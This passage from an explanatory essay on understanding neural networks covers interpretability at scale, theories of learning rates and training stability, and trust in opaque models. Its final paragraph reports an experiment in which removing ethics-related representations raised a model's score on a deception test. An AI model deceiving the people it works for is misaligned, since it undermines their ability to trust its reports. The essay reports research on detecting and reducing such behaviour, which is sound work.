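Bai and colleagues could explain much of how their two-layer network multiplied, while circuit tracing gave insight into how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled only a quarter of the prompts tried. This is consistent with analysis getting harder as networks grow, but the difference may instead come from the range of abilities, since the small network did one arithmetic task and Claude does thousands of tasks.

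Results with the Jacobian lens point the other way, if anything. Swaps worked more often in Sonnet and Opus than in the smaller Haiku. When the researchers told a model to keep a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. Larger models may simply represent such concepts more distinctly. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how this part of the network changes with size, and three models from one company are too few to establish it.

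*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the internal representations of different networks become more similar as the networks grow and improve, even when one learned from text and another from pictures. If this is right, analysts could apply what they learn about one network to another. But the paper also cites recent work that found the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

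A cleaner test would apply one method to networks that differ only in size and compare how well it predicts the effects of interventions, using the same questions for each network. It would also have to measure the analysts' labour, because a method that explains the same share of behaviour at every size still becomes impractical if people have to label a hundred times as many features in the largest network.

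### Theories of how networks learn

A circuit explains one trained network at a time, but Simon and colleagues argue that a general mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They compare this theory to physics and the tracing of mechanisms to biology.

Their most practical example concerns the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The best rate for a small network is normally wrong for a large one, and developers can't afford to try many rates on their largest models. To see why the best rate changes, suppose 100 hidden units all have an activation of 1, the error is 0.8 and the rate is 0.001. By the training rule from the horse-and-fish network, the output moves by 100 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.08. With 10,000 hidden units, the same rate moves it by 8, which is ten times the error.

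Dividing the rate by the number of hidden units fixes this. A rate of 0.1/*n* moves the output by 0.08 whether *n* is 100 or 10,000. In the general theory, the rate is a constant multiplied by a power of the network's width, and the choice of power determines whether training stays stable as the width grows without limit. Only two kinds of outcome are neither trivial nor explosive. The hidden units' features either stay frozen as they were before training or keep developing, and most tasks require them to develop.

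Yang and colleagues used the second kind in 2022 to choose settings on small models and transfer them to large ones. Simon and colleagues show the effect in transformers of different widths trained on the same text. As the networks got wider, the best learning rate fell with ordinary settings but stayed nearly constant with the theory's settings. However, the theory describes the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. That depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width increases.

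Another result describes the path that training takes. In a simple model, the error forms a valley, and a weight at distance *w* from the bottom has an error of ½*sw*², where *s* is the valley's curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies *w* by 1 − η*s*. If η is 0.1 and *s* is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. If *s* is 21, the factor is −1.1 and each jump is larger than the last. The boundary between converging and diverging is *s* = 2/η, which is 20 here.

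In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the sharpness of a typical network rises to around this boundary of 2/η and stays there, though one might expect training to avoid the boundary or fail beyond it. Theorists have worked out that the sharpness stops rising because the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain in general why it rises. These findings help predict how networks behave in training, but they don't describe what a network has learned.

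Simon and colleagues answer several common doubts about their programme. Some people object that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that successful deep networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that major sciences usually took decades too. Others point out that theorists can solve only systems far more primitive than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model would take a long time, and for now they hope for useful theories of individual parts, such as the rule for the learning rate.

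Hanson's remark about a mass of details is a more serious difficulty. Much of what a network does comes from its data, and there may be no short theory of the data. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. They accept that their programme needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. They regard the study of mechanisms as largely qualitative. Its common assumptions, such as that a feature is a direction and that complex computations are built from simpler modules, still need a mathematical account of when they hold. The assumption about modules is close to what Boiten denies.

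### Intelligence, repair, trust and design

Yudkowsky compared building AI without understanding it to building a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly. He said a builder needs the concept of lift. Simon and colleagues instead say that trial and error, with some inspiration from nature, produced aeroplanes, which then helped to motivate aerodynamic theory. The Wright brothers partly fit both accounts, since they measured lift on model wings in a wind tunnel before they flew but had no complete theory of it. Developers who extrapolate loss curves similarly have measurements but no complete theory.

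Brains show that an opaque system can be intelligent. Nobody can trace how a person arrives at most thoughts, and people were intelligent long before anyone knew what neurons were. Simon and colleagues describe the training and use of large models as still "more alchemy than science", which is similar to Yudkowsky's complaint in 2008. But the progress of language models shows that this lack of understanding did not hold the field back for long.

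Networks are easier to study than brains in that researchers can record every weight and activation, repeat a computation exactly, and change one number at a time. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to understanding networks is complexity, not hidden information. Complexity can be enough to prevent understanding, as it was when neuroscientists' methods failed to explain a fully mapped computer chip.

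Opacity matters more when a model needs repair. A developer who can't find the cause of a wrong answer can retrain the model or edit a fact, but then has to look for side effects across everything else the model does. Researchers can sometimes make a precise change to a single computation, as they did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". But they made that change on one question at a time and held it in place while the model ran. A permanent repair would have to work on questions that nobody had examined.

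The comparison with people only partly justifies trusting networks. Patients trust surgeons without anyone having inspected their neurons, because surgeons have passed examinations, have a track record and are accountable for their mistakes. But patients also know roughly how people go wrong, and a network may fail in ways no person would. Boiten proposes using networks as components in limited roles, where something else can detect their errors, or combining them with explicit knowledge or theorem provers. A proof checker can verify a correct proof from any source, however opaque. No such checker exists for medical opinions or business plans, so opacity remains a reason for caution there.

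Understanding a network also lets people design a change to it instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever works. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted tasks, although the training had included no examples of the better behaviour. Removing a set of ethics-related representations undid part of the improvement, raising the model's score on a test of deception from 0.05 to 0.23. The rest of the improvement came from something their list of words, or the lens itself, had missed.
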